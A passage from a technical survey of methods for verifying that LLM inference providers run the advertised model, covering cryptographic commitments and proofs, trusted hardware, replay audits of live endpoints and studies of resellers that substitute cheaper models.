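Anchuri and colleagues found that the activations of two models often differ noticeably only in late layers. Checking single neurons at random would be simpler than checking a path, but a check in an early layer would usually pass even if the provider had used a different model. A path also connects the output to the input, which the client knows and the provider can't change.

Their security theorem is about a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace. It has two conditions. The first, trace separation, is that if the two models' outputs differ by more than a set amount, their traces do too, except with probability ε_sep. The second is that the test accepts a trace this far from the honest one with a probability of at most ε_tst. The probability that a substantially wrong output passes is then

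ε ≤ ε_tst + ε_sep.

The provider can succeed only if the two traces happen to be similar or the test misses a difference between them, so its chance of success is at most the sum of those two probabilities. If they are 1% and 2%, that chance is at most 3%.

The theorem doesn't establish how large these probabilities are for real models. Anchuri and colleagues therefore trained two copies of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They used 3,522 dog pictures that both copies recognised, and followed 50 random paths for each. The average difference in activations along a path was never below 0.070. They also compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base model, whose weights differ from the chat version's by about 5%. Over 25 texts, the average difference rose from 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267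 in the last.

These results support trace separation, but they are weaker evidence for the client's test. The reported differences are distances from the honest model's activations, which the client doesn't have. The client can only check whether each claimed activation follows from the claimed activations before it, within a small tolerance for rounding. The language model experiment didn't include a quantized copy of the advertised model, and the theorem doesn't cover a copy whose outputs are nearly the same.

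A more determined provider could serve text from a substitute model and invent a trace that fits the advertised weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried to construct such traces for Llama-2-7B by gradient descent, the method normally used to train models. In about 3.5 million path checks, the average distance from the honest activations never fell below 0.373. But they acknowledge that other attacks may work and leave security against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem.

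Small changes are hard to catch by sampling random paths. If a provider changes a single neuron in a layer of N, a random path has a 1/N chance of passing through it. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, the client would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding the change. At 3.4 MB per path, separate proofs would total 42 GB, three times the size of the model.

The provider paid by laptop brand C could exploit this by running the advertised model correctly and then raising only the score of the token for brand C. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a random path would start at that score once in 32,000 times. The client could always start at the token it received, but the provider could then change a neuron one layer earlier. A provider that substitutes a cheaper model is easier to catch, because its activations are wrong almost everywhere.

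The method's main advantage is its low cost. Anchuri and colleagues compared it with zkLLM, a system that produces validity proofs, on Llama-2-7B:

| | Path test | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's extra time | About 6 milliseconds | 388 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 3.4 MB | 183 KB |
| Client's checking time | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |

The path test reveals weights and activations to the client, so in its current form it suits open-weight models.

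### Shorter openings

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) aims to make openings smaller and to choose them better. The provider treats its activations as a multidimensional grid, fits a polynomial to them and commits to it. It can then prove the value at any one point with a short proof. A "Terkle tree" combines many such commitments under one root. The client concentrates on the layers that a scoring method rates as most important for the output, rather than picking layers at random. For LLaMA2, the scheme added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and the client's check took 0.12% of the inference time.

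In a test with 16.8 million entries, checking took about 12 milliseconds with a Terkle tree and 17 seconds with a Merkle tree. Both trees had 64 branches at each node, which is a poor choice for a Merkle tree because its proofs need 63 neighbouring hashes at each of four levels, or 252 in total, compared with 24 for a Merkle tree with two branches at each node.

An opening proves that the provider committed to a certain value, but not that the advertised model produced it. Baser and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their protection against wrong outputs is statistical and depends on which positions the client checks.

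### CommitLLM and Freivalds' check

In April 2026, LambdaClass and the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems (CCSD) announced CommitLLM, which checks whole matrix multiplications instead of single neurons. The provider runs the model on its GPUs as usual and returns a short receipt that commits it to the trace. If the client challenges a token, the provider opens the trace at that position, and the client checks it on an ordinary CPU.

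The client uses a method called Freivalds' check. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying a weight matrix W by a vector x gives z. The client has chosen a secret random vector r in advance and calculated v = rW once. It now only has to check whether

v · x = r · z.

If W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and x is (5, 6), the correct result is (17, 39). With r = (2, 3), v is (11, 16). Then v · x is 55 + 96 = 151, and r · z is 34 + 117 = 151. If the provider claims (17, 40), r · z is 154 and the check fails. A provider that knew r could claim (20, 37), which is wrong but also gives 151, so r must stay secret. If the client picks the entries of r from p possible values, with p prime, and calculates modulo p, a wrong result passes with probability at most 1/p.

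Multiplying by a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns takes 16.8 million individual products, while the check takes 8,192. The check covers every entry of z, so changing a single neuron no longer helps the provider. This closes the path test's 1/N gap for the tokens and layers that the client checks. But the client must either calculate v for every matrix from the public weights or trust someone else to do it.

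Freivalds' check requires exact arithmetic, which is possible in the tested models because their weights and activations are 8-bit whole numbers. But GPUs calculate attention in 16-bit floating point, so the client recalculates it and accepts small deviations. In tests of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on texts of more than 1,000 tokens, LambdaClass found that over 99.8% of the recalculated values were within one step of the provider's on the 8-bit scale. The largest deviations were 8 and 9 steps. These figures come from honest runs, so they don't show how far a dishonest provider could move an answer within the same margin.

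A routine audit covers ten layers and a sample of the cached attention data for earlier tokens, so it can miss a false entry elsewhere. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a routine audit takes the client 1.3 milliseconds per token. A full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. Recording the trace slows generation by 12% to 14%. The provider also has to finish the commitment, which currently delays the response further, and store the trace until the audit period ends.

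### Recognising a model by its features

The client can also check whether the activations look like those of the advertised model, without repeating any of the model's arithmetic. In Liu's protocol, the provider commits to a summary of the activations at each token position. The summary contains the 32 strongest features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often match these features to something recognisable, such as a grammatical pattern.

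The client compares the opened positions with reference values from 96 test prompts on subjects such as grammar, arithmetic and factual knowledge. For each feature, it calculates

|f − μ| / σ,

where f is the provider's value, μ is the reference value and σ is the normal variation between honest runs. It rejects the answer if the average is too high. For Qwen3-1.7B, Liu set the limit at 1.509, the highest score in 112 honest runs. The most successful substitute, which Liu had fine-tuned to imitate the features, scored 4.19. Making up features without running the advertised model at all gave a score of at least 37.

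No false alarms occurred in 112 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%, which would mean 26 false accusations in 1,000 audits of honest answers. The substitutes tested were different models, and none was a quantized copy of the advertised one. The method adds at most 2.1% to running time when the server processes 32 requests together, but 18.5% when it processes one.

All 17 substitutes passed the comparison check, which Liu modelled on *SVIP*. In that earlier protocol, the client receives the answer and then uses a secret to test the provider's activations.

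### What validity proofs cost

A validity proof can cover every step of an inference, and the client doesn't need to see the weights or the trace. But producing the proof takes far more computation than the inference itself. Many validity-proof systems use the sum-check protocol, which resembles a dispute game with only one server. Each round reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a shorter one.

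Suppose the provider claims that g(x, y) = 2x + 3y + xy adds up to 11 over the four points where x and y are 0 or 1.

1. The provider sends s(x) = 5x + 3, which should equal g(x, 0) + g(x, 1). The client checks that s(0) + s(1) = 3 + 8 = 11.
2. The client picks a random x, say 4, and calculates s(4) = 23. The provider sends t(y) = 7y + 8, which should equal g(4, y), and the client checks that t(0) + t(1) = 8 + 15 = 23.
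3. The client picks a random y, say 7, and calculates t(7) = 57. It then calculates g(4, 7) = 8 + 21 + 28 = 57 directly.

A provider that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so they almost certainly differ at a random x from a very large range, and the provider has to defend another false claim in the next round. A sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds, and the client still calculates only one value of g. In a real proof, the provider supplies this value with evidence that it matches a commitment. Matrix multiplications consist of such sums. For functions such as softmax, the provider proves that its inputs and outputs appear in a table of correct values.

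In 2025, *zkGPT* proved an inference with GPT-2, a small model, in less than 25 seconds. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) covers all the tokens of an answer. It proves 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and the client checks a proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. It saves work by proving that the finished text is correct instead of reproducing the token-by-token generation. At that rate, a 500-token answer from Gemma 3 would still take almost six minutes to prove. Dividing the work among several machines raised the rate to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute.

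The customer can read the answer while the provider is still working on the proof. An agent that makes payments would have to wait for the proof, just as it would have to wait for a challenge window to close, but it wouldn't depend on somebody checking the answer during that time.

### Proving only part of an inference

Sampled Layerwise Proofs, the system in *Seal, Then Sample*, reduces the proving work by proving only some of the computation. The provider divides the inference into chunks and commits to the activations at every boundary. It then proves the first and last chunks, which contain the prompt and the answer, along with a random selection of the others. The table shows the results for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters divided into 47 chunks, on a text of at most eight tokens. The last two columns give the probability that the selection includes a false chunk.

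| Chunks proved | Provider's time | Size of the proof | One false chunk | Three false chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 s | 0.07 MiB | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 159 s | 1.25 MiB | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| 7 | 277 s | 1.77 MiB | 11.1% | 30.4% |
| 12 | 325 s | 5.08 MiB | 22.2% | 53.9% |
| 47 | 1,256 s | 25.98 MiB | 100% | 100% |

Proving seven chunks takes 22% of the time needed to prove all 47. With about the same average proving time, the provider could instead prove 22% of its answers completely, chosen at random after it had committed to all of them. That would expose a false answer 22% of the time, even if only one chunk was wrong. Proving seven chunks of every answer is better only if at least three chunks are false, which is likely when a provider uses a different model but not when it makes one targeted change.

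Proving time depends mostly on the size of the model rather than the length of the text, so the provider can save time by proving several requests together. Twelve requests took 182 seconds, about 15 seconds each, compared with 99 seconds for a single request. But all twelve share the same selection of chunks, so if that selection misses a false chunk, the client can't catch it through the other requests.

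*Seal, Then Sample* also reports a test with Llama-2-70B. The provider proved five of 163 chunks in 21 minutes, and the client checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. If a single chunk had been false, the sample would have had only a 1.9% chance of including it. The inference took about 13 hours because it ran in integer arithmetic on CPUs.

These proofs rely on public parameters, and whoever generates them may learn a secret that lets them prove false statements. The prototype produced its own parameters for testing, but a real service would have to get them from a procedure that its customers trust.

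### The surrogate problem

Proof systems work with exact numbers, so most of them prove a whole-number surrogate for the advertised model instead of the floating-point version that a commercial engine runs. In the TinyLlama tests, the surrogate and the original chose the same top token at 84.8% to 84.9% of 334,705 positions. If the disagreements were independent, the two would match on 20 tokens in a row about 4% of the time.

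A provider therefore can't generate text with its normal engine and then prove it with the surrogate. At many positions, the surrogate would have chosen a different token, so an honest provider couldn't produce a proof. Song adds that under strict secrecy, even a missing proof reveals something about the hidden activations.

The provider could serve the surrogate, and the proof would then apply to what the customer received. But this is slower, and the proof doesn't show that the surrogate is a good copy of the original. An early version of the TinyLlama surrogate rounded the values passed between layers to 12 bits and produced meaningless fragments, and the provider could have correctly proved that they came from this version. Using about 24 bits for these values fixed the output.

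Better conversions can reduce the difference. Gailly and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy, and *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports results closer to the original arithmetic than those of earlier proof systems. But a surrogate can match the original model's test accuracy and still generate different text.

### Proving the distance from a reference model

*IMMACULATE* avoids the surrogate problem by comparing the engine's committed logits with those of the full-precision model, so the served text doesn't have to match exactly. For an audited request, the provider runs the full-precision model on the same text and proves how far the two sets of token probabilities, p and q, are apart:

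distance = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|.

If the engine gives three laptop brands probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, and the reference model gives them 30%, 35% and 35%, the distance is 0.1. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of positions when the engine used BF16 as advertised. The share rose to 1.7% when the engine used 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8) and to 11% when it ran the 8-billion-parameter version instead.

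The auditor flags an answer if it contains too many large distances. The test detected 42% to 99% of answers from a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers generated in FP8. None of the honest answers failed. The estimated false-alarm rate of less than one in 100,000 is an extrapolation, because the experiment included only a few thousand answers.

Repeated audits make up for low detection rates, but the auditor also has to allow for false alarms. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 answers a day and accuses the provider if it flags more than three. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the auditor detects 1% of those, it will flag an average of three answers a day. It will flag more than three on about 35% of days, which gives it about a 95% chance of accusing the provider within a week. If the estimated false-alarm rate is right, the chance of accusing an honest provider is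 less than one in ten million per day.

Storing and committing to the logits slows the provider by at most about 1%. An audit takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original inference, but only a tiny share of requests need one. *IMMACULATE* describes the method as independent of trusted hardware, but the prototype's proof comes from an enclave in an Intel processor. The prototype doesn't need special GPUs, but the auditor has to trust Intel unless the provider supplies a cryptographic proof instead.

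### Proofs with a tolerance for native arithmetic

Song's FlashProve-Next tries to prove what the engine actually computed, including its floating-point rounding. The provider commits to a tolerance for each operator. For a sampled block of the computation, the proof computes a reference result from the engine's recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is within the committed tolerance. Each check starts from recorded values, so rounding differences don't build up from one check to the next. TAO's challengers apply tolerances in a similar way, but in FlashProve-Next the provider has to prove that it stayed within them, and the weights remain hidden.

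In tests with five models, no honest result exceeded the tolerance in about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplications and 1.96 million rows of other operations. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, producing an 8 MiB proof took 450 seconds on a GPU, and checking a proof of that size took 10 milliseconds on a CPU. Song has computer-checked proofs for important parts of the design, but has not yet proved that the version used in this test keeps the weights secret.

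The guarantee covers only large deviations. By default, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, measured by cost, or replace just under half of the tokens in every answer. This limit determines how many samples the proof needs. If half of the blocks are bad, 105 random samples all miss them with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A formula selects the samples, so Song assumes that a dishonest provider might try up to 2⁶⁴ times. Its overall chance of success is then at most

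2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups, or 315 in total. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would require 2,073 samples and 6.6 times as much work per proof. The 450 seconds were measured in a weaker setting that uses 153 samples and gets its random selection from outside.

Song chose the default limit with common ways providers save money in mind. If a cheaper model answers, practically every block is bad, and quantizing all the matrix multiplications made at least 68% of the computation bad in one test. But a provider could replace just under half of the tokens without exceeding the limit, more than enough to change a recommendation.

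Song also describes a way for a provider to skip much of the computation without exceeding the limit. In a model with 80 layers, the provider could set the values for the earlier part of a long prompt to zero after the sixth layer. This would save roughly 70% of the work of reading the prompt, but the system would count only about 4% of the computation as bad. Song considers this too unusual to include in the guarantee and hasn't measured how it would affect the answers.

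### Two servers or a trusted chip

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) divides the work between two servers. Unlike the protocol by Canetti and colleagues, which requires at least one honest server, it allows both to be dishonest as long as they don't cooperate. The client checks the result using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. For Llama 2-70B, the client needs 179 MB of storage, compared with 140 GB to run the model. That is much more than a 32-byte state root, but small enough for a phone.

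Neither server learns the prompt, so the client doesn't have to choose between privacy and verification. According to Gupta and colleagues, each server does no more work than in a normal inference, and the protocol is 11 to 14 times faster than SIGMA, an earlier system that kept prompts private but couldn't verify answers. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) adds verification to SIGMA. One of its protocols is about 15 times faster than the best validity proofs for one forward pass of Llama-2-7B but gives weaker guarantees. A customer who uses two servers still has to find two companies to run them that won't share data, and may have no way to tell if they do.

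Hardware attestation needs no challenger, but the customer must trust the chip maker. The provider runs the model in an enclave, and the customer checks that the chip's signed statement matches the expected software and weights. Song notes that the customer therefore relies on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on nobody being able to extract the chip's secrets by observing its behaviour. *IMMACULATE* puts the slowdown on NVIDIA's H100 at about 20% and notes that providers can use this method only on certain NVIDIA GPUs, not on chips such as Google's TPUs. Some companies already sell this service, including Phala, whose *Private Inference* page advertises attestation reports and signed receipts for models from several providers. In November 2026, the page showed traffic of 648,000 tokens a day on the model marketplace OpenRouter, or about 1,300 answers of 500 tokens each.

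## Replay audits and observations of live endpoints

Commitments, proofs and attested chips all need the provider's cooperation. An ordinary endpoint returns only text, so auditors of live services have to infer from that text what the provider ran. They compare the text with output from a reference, either the developer's own endpoint or a copy of the model that the auditors run themselves.

### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

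Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many other companies sell access to them. In 2025, users complained that the models handled tools differently from one vendor to the next. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests this with 4,000 requests in which the model can either answer directly or call a tool, such as a search function. It then compares the vendor's decisions with those of the official endpoint:

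similarity = 2 × (requests where both call a tool) / (vendor's tool calls + official tool calls).

Karvonen and colleagues cite results from autumn 2025 in which some vendors' outputs had a similarity of only 61% to 72% to the official endpoint's, apparently on a slightly different measure. Part of this difference is normal variation, because the official endpoint's outputs also differ between runs. In a November 2025 test of Kimi K2 Thinking at a temperature of 1, repeated runs of the official endpoint had an average similarity of 76%, so Moonshot AI accepted anything above 73%. Nine of eleven outside vendors passed, and the other two scored 72% and 68%. For an earlier model, Kimi K2 0905, ten of twelve vendors passed a threshold of 80%, and the other two scored 70% and 51%.

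The score is a crude measure. The vendor with 68% called a tool in 3,657 of the 4,000 requests, while the official endpoint did so in 1,958. An endpoint that called a tool every time would score 2 × 1,958 / (4,000 + 1,958), or 66%, which is only slightly lower than this vendor's score.

The same test counts how many tool calls have the correct format. With Kimi K2 0905, four vendors got only 72% or 73% right, compared with 100% for the official endpoint. But the open-source engine SGLang, tested the same way, also got 73%. The four vendors had probably not turned on guided decoding, which forces the output into the required format. Moonshot recommends it to all vendors.

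Other causes were also mundane. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to download versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot attributes a significant portion of the strange benchmark scores to wrong sampling settings. It also found widespread differences between its own endpoint and those of other companies. Moonshot's newer test suite includes long mathematics problems, which expose cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. The full suite takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, which is too long for a customer who wants to check an answer.

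### Anthropic's serving bugs

Developers also make mistakes when they serve their own models. In August and September 2025, customers of Anthropic complained that its Claude models had become worse. InfoQ (2025) reported that the company traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs:

- A routing error related to the context window affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31.
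- A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the output of three models, for four days in two of them and nine days in the third.
- A compiler bug disrupted the selection of tokens in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

According to Karvonen and colleagues, one bug went undetected for weeks and kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens. Customers saw Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of hardware, and each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. The incident log *Model output quality* (2025) shows that the company had mitigated all of the bugs by September 12.

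The bugs InfoQ describes were in routing, server settings and token selection, so a commitment to the weights alone would not have revealed them. Customers could not replay their requests because Claude's weights are secret, but Anthropic could have run a sample of the served text through a reference copy of the model.

A later case shows that a product can malfunction even when the endpoint it uses works correctly. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that reached different users at different times in March and April 2026. The changes did not affect the API or the weights, so even a perfect audit of the API would not have detected them.

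### Audits of resellers

Resellers that advertise expensive models at low prices have a reason to serve customers a worse model, while Anthropic had no obvious reason to do so. Zhang and colleagues found 17 unofficial resellers whose endpoints appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Fifteen of the resellers belonged to anonymous individuals. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three popular services. Eleven (45.8%) failed a test that matches a model's answers to those of known models, and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% correctly through Google's own API but about 37% through the resellers.

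Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which offer models from several companies through one account. One test checks for dropped context by giving the model an identity and a user preference, changing the preference halfway through a 25-turn conversation, and asking about both at the end. A gateway that silently removes the early turns will fail. The paper reports substituted models, worse memory and charges that differed from the published prices.

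The most detailed audit so far covers 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose 25 questions for each model that the model usually answered correctly but at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked the resellers each question five times and compared the answers with fresh ones from the official API. The method for choosing questions comes from *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by facts at the edge of their knowledge.

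Seven of ten low-price resellers differed from the official API for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap this large between the groups would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The differences varied widely in size. One reseller answered 47 of 115 Opus 5 questions correctly, while the official API answered all 115 correctly. Another counted as different because it scored 94% instead of 99%.

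A reseller that passed may still have substituted some answers. Wu and colleagues measured what their test could detect by mixing real answers from cheaper models into official ones. The test detected the substitution every time when Claude Haiku 4.5 answers replaced a quarter of those from Opus 5, but in only 4% of cases when GPT-6 Luna answers replaced a quarter of those from Astra. When Luna supplied half the answers, the test still missed the substitution in 22% of cases.

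Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of reseller and model. Seven combinations switched between suspicious and unsuspicious. One reseller that had matched the official Astra in the first round scored 25 percentage points below it in the second. They did not run the official API against itself in the same way, so they can't tell how many of these changes were due to chance.

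Five resellers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. At one of them, the account balance confirmed that the customer paid for the extra tokens. The reseller may have added a long hidden prompt or inflated the count. A commitment to the hidden prompt and the token count would show which happened.

None of these audits used a random sample of services, so their percentages do not estimate how common cheating is in the market.

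### Replaying text with a shared seed

For an open-weight model, an auditor can compare individual tokens instead of scores on a set of questions. Token-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, compares the provider's tokens with what a reference copy would have chosen using the same random numbers. It works as follows:

1. The provider generates a text with a seed that the verifier knows.
2. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives it the logits at every position.
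3. It recreates the random noise from the seed, multiplies it by the temperature and adds it to the logits. The token with the highest total is the one it expects.
4. If the provider's token is the same, the score is 0. Otherwise, the score is the difference between the two totals.
5. The verifier caps very large scores, averages the scores of many tokens and compares the average with a threshold taken from honest runs.

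If v is the token the verifier expects, t is the provider's token, ℓ is a logit, g is the noise and T is the temperature, then

score = (ℓ(v) + T·g(v)) − (ℓ(t) + T·g(t)).

In the earlier example of Gumbel-Max sampling, three tokens had totals of 1.5, 1.9 and 0.3, so the verifier selects the second. A provider would get a score of 0.4 for returning the first token and 1.6 for returning the third. Rounding usually changes the choice only when two totals are almost equal, so honest mismatches tend to have low scores. A different model also produces mismatches where the totals are far apart.

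The table shows results for two models, using vLLM on an H200 GPU as the reference. The average scores leave out the rare tokens that the verifier's sampling filters would have excluded.

| How the provider ran the model | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens that match | Average score | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens that match | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same GPU type and software | 99% | 0.00 | 100% | 0.00 |
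| A100 GPU | 99% | 0.00 | 97% | 0.02 |
| Hugging Face software | 99% | 0.00 | 95% | 0.06 |
| 8-bit attention cache | 97% | 0.01 | 96% | 0.02 |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 0.04 | 93% | 0.05 |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 0.51 | 85% | 0.27 |

Most tokens match even with the wrong seed, because the model usually gives one token nearly all the probability, so the sampling noise rarely changes which token is chosen. A 90% match rate is therefore poor evidence of honesty, and the verifier needs to check many tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a batch of 300 tokens from the 4-bit copy had a higher average score than an honest batch in more than 99.9% of comparisons (an AUC above 0.999). Reliably detecting an 8-bit attention cache took thousands of tokens.

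The row for Hugging Face software shows that an audit's outcome can depend heavily on what the auditor considers honest. The software ran the correct Qwen3-30B-A3B weights at full precision but had a higher average score than the 4-bit copy. Karvonen and colleagues excluded it from their main set of honest runs because its deviations were too large, and they let the user decide whether such differences are acceptable. An honest provider using this software could therefore fail an audit calibrated on vLLM.

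They also simulated a bug somewhat like Anthropic's, in which the sampler picked uniformly at random from the model's top few choices for 1% of tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average score revealed the bug quickly. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average missed the version that picked between the top two tokens, but a statistic that counted only the most extreme scores detected it within 10,000 tokens.

The shared seed also makes it harder for a provider to deceive the auditor. A simpler test ignores the seed and measures how probable the provider's tokens are under the reference model. A provider running a 4-bit copy of the model can pass this test by lowering the temperature from 1.0 to about 0.9, which makes its text look as probable as the original's. Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the copy.

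### Five providers of Llama 3.1 8B

At temperature 0, sampling adds no noise, so an auditor can replay a public endpoint's answers without sharing a seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B, and scored about 500,000 tokens per company.

Groq's score fell between those of a full 16-bit copy and a copy with an 8-bit cache, which fits the near-16-bit service it advertised. SiliconFlow advertised an 8-bit service, and its score was close to that of an 8-bit copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. The outdated chat template mentioned earlier probably explains much of the difference for Cerebras and DeepInfra. The study offers no specific explanation for Hyperbolic's difference.

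An audit like this can confirm what an honest provider says about its service, but a dishonest one can evade it easily. Most customers use a temperature above 0, so the provider could run the advertised model only for requests at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for everything else. To make those other requests auditable, providers would have to accept a seed from the customer and disclose how they turn it into noise.

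### Fingerprints of activations

Tokens reveal little about which model ran, because a slightly wrong model usually produces the same token. Activations differ at every position, so an audit can be much shorter if the provider records them. TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues, 2025) stores the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer, encoded as a polynomial to save space. A verifier then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations.

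Activation-DiFR, the second method of Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the activations by a random matrix that both sides know. This reduces the 4,096 or more values at each token to far fewer (2, 8 or 32 in the main comparison) while roughly preserving the distance between any two sets of activations. In their tests, it detected 4-bit weights from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. In the hardest case, with an A100 on one side and an H200 on the other, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to reach an AUC of 0.999, while TOPLOC needed 32.

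Neither method checks how the provider chose the words, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining activations with Token-DiFR when the stakes are high.

The verifier reads a finished text, which is reportedly often three to five times faster than generating it. VeriLLM, a protocol for networks of independent providers, relies on the same difference, and its reported cost of checking is about 1% of the cost of inference. These figures may differ because their baselines differ. A server that generates one text at a time wastes most of its capacity, so reading saves far more there than on a busy server that handles many requests together.

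### Tests without the provider's help

If the provider shares neither a seed nor activations, an auditor can only compare the distribution of its answers with that of a reference. Model equality testing (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted reference copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) notes that 11 of 31 commercial Llama endpoints failed this test. The rank-based uniformity test (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ranks one answer from the endpoint among about 100 from the reference copy. If both run the same model, every rank is equally likely.

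These tests also react to harmless differences, such as a default system prompt or a penalty for repeated words. When *API-TAIL* set the thresholds high enough to tolerate such settings, adapted versions of both tests never detected an endpoint that replaced 10% of its short answers.

The method proposed there starts from how surprising each answer is to a reference copy. For every token, it subtracts the surprise the model would expect on average from the surprise of the actual token. It adds up these differences and divides by their expected spread:

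z = Σ (surprise − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance).

An unusual temperature or a penalty shifts z for all answers together, so the method first picks the temperature that brings the sum of the z values closest to zero. A substitute model leaves a few answers that remain strange at any temperature. The auditor suspects the provider if more than about five to eight of 200 answers have z above 3. The audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes on a GPU.

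The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that the study classed as honest. The study simulated substitution by mixing in real answers from other models. When these replaced 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, served by its own developer. With ordinary long answers, the method detected it at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of them. By contrast, 79% to 99% of audits flagged an endpoint that openly added its own system prompt.

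The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* need the model's weights. Model equality testing can use a trusted endpoint as its reference, but it compares whole answers. Bruckner also needs only a trusted endpoint, and asks for a single word. Models are bad at picking things at random, and each is bad in its own way. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly says 47 and Llama 3.3 mostly says 53, while Qwen3-Max said 42 all 30 times. The full test has ten such questions in four languages. To compare two endpoints with answer distributions p and q, Bruckner calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence for each question:

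distance = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i).

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one endpoint always returns 42 and the other returns 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the distance is 0.31.

The study collected 326,047 answers from 165 models for $34.44. At the threshold where both kinds of error are equally frequent, the test rejects 7.3% of true claims about a model's identity and accepts 7.3% of false ones. If five of 100 endpoints served the wrong model, the test would correctly flag about five and wrongly flag about seven, so most of the flagged endpoints would be honest. The test is a cheap way to choose which endpoints to investigate further.

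Its results on live services need similar caution. Bruckner could compare 34 pairs of endpoints where two companies served the same model. Ten of these pairs differed by more than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. This is unusual for what should be the same model, but most pairs of different models differ much more. The endpoint for Palmyra X5, which Writer sells as its own model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as a model normally is to itself. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. The test excludes models that always reason before they answer.

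### Why an audit report is not a fraud proof

These methods work best when a provider departs from its specification all the time, because small differences add up over thousands of tokens. A single false answer is much harder to prove. Suppose the provider paid by laptop brand C changes one word in a 300-token answer, and that word has a Token-DiFR score of 1.6. The change raises the answer's average score by 1.6/300, or about 0.005, while 4-bit weights raise the average by about 0.04.

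Looking for individual suspicious tokens does not solve the problem, because a rule that condemned a provider for a single token ruled out by the verifier's filters would punish many honest providers. In the honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the filters would have completely ruled out about four tokens in 10,000, even with the same GPU type and software. If such tokens occur independently, about 11% of honest 300-token answers contain at least one.

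Even strong evidence of a systematic departure does not convince a stranger as a fraud proof does. Without a signed receipt, a dishonest auditor could have invented the answers. With a receipt, the stranger still depends on the auditor's reference copy, its settings and the runs used to set the threshold. If the model is open-weight, the stranger could repeat the calculation, but that takes the weights and a GPU, so they would no longer be a light client. If it is closed-weight, the reference is the official API, which may have changed since the audit. Zhang and colleagues add that a reseller that passes an audit may later switch models.

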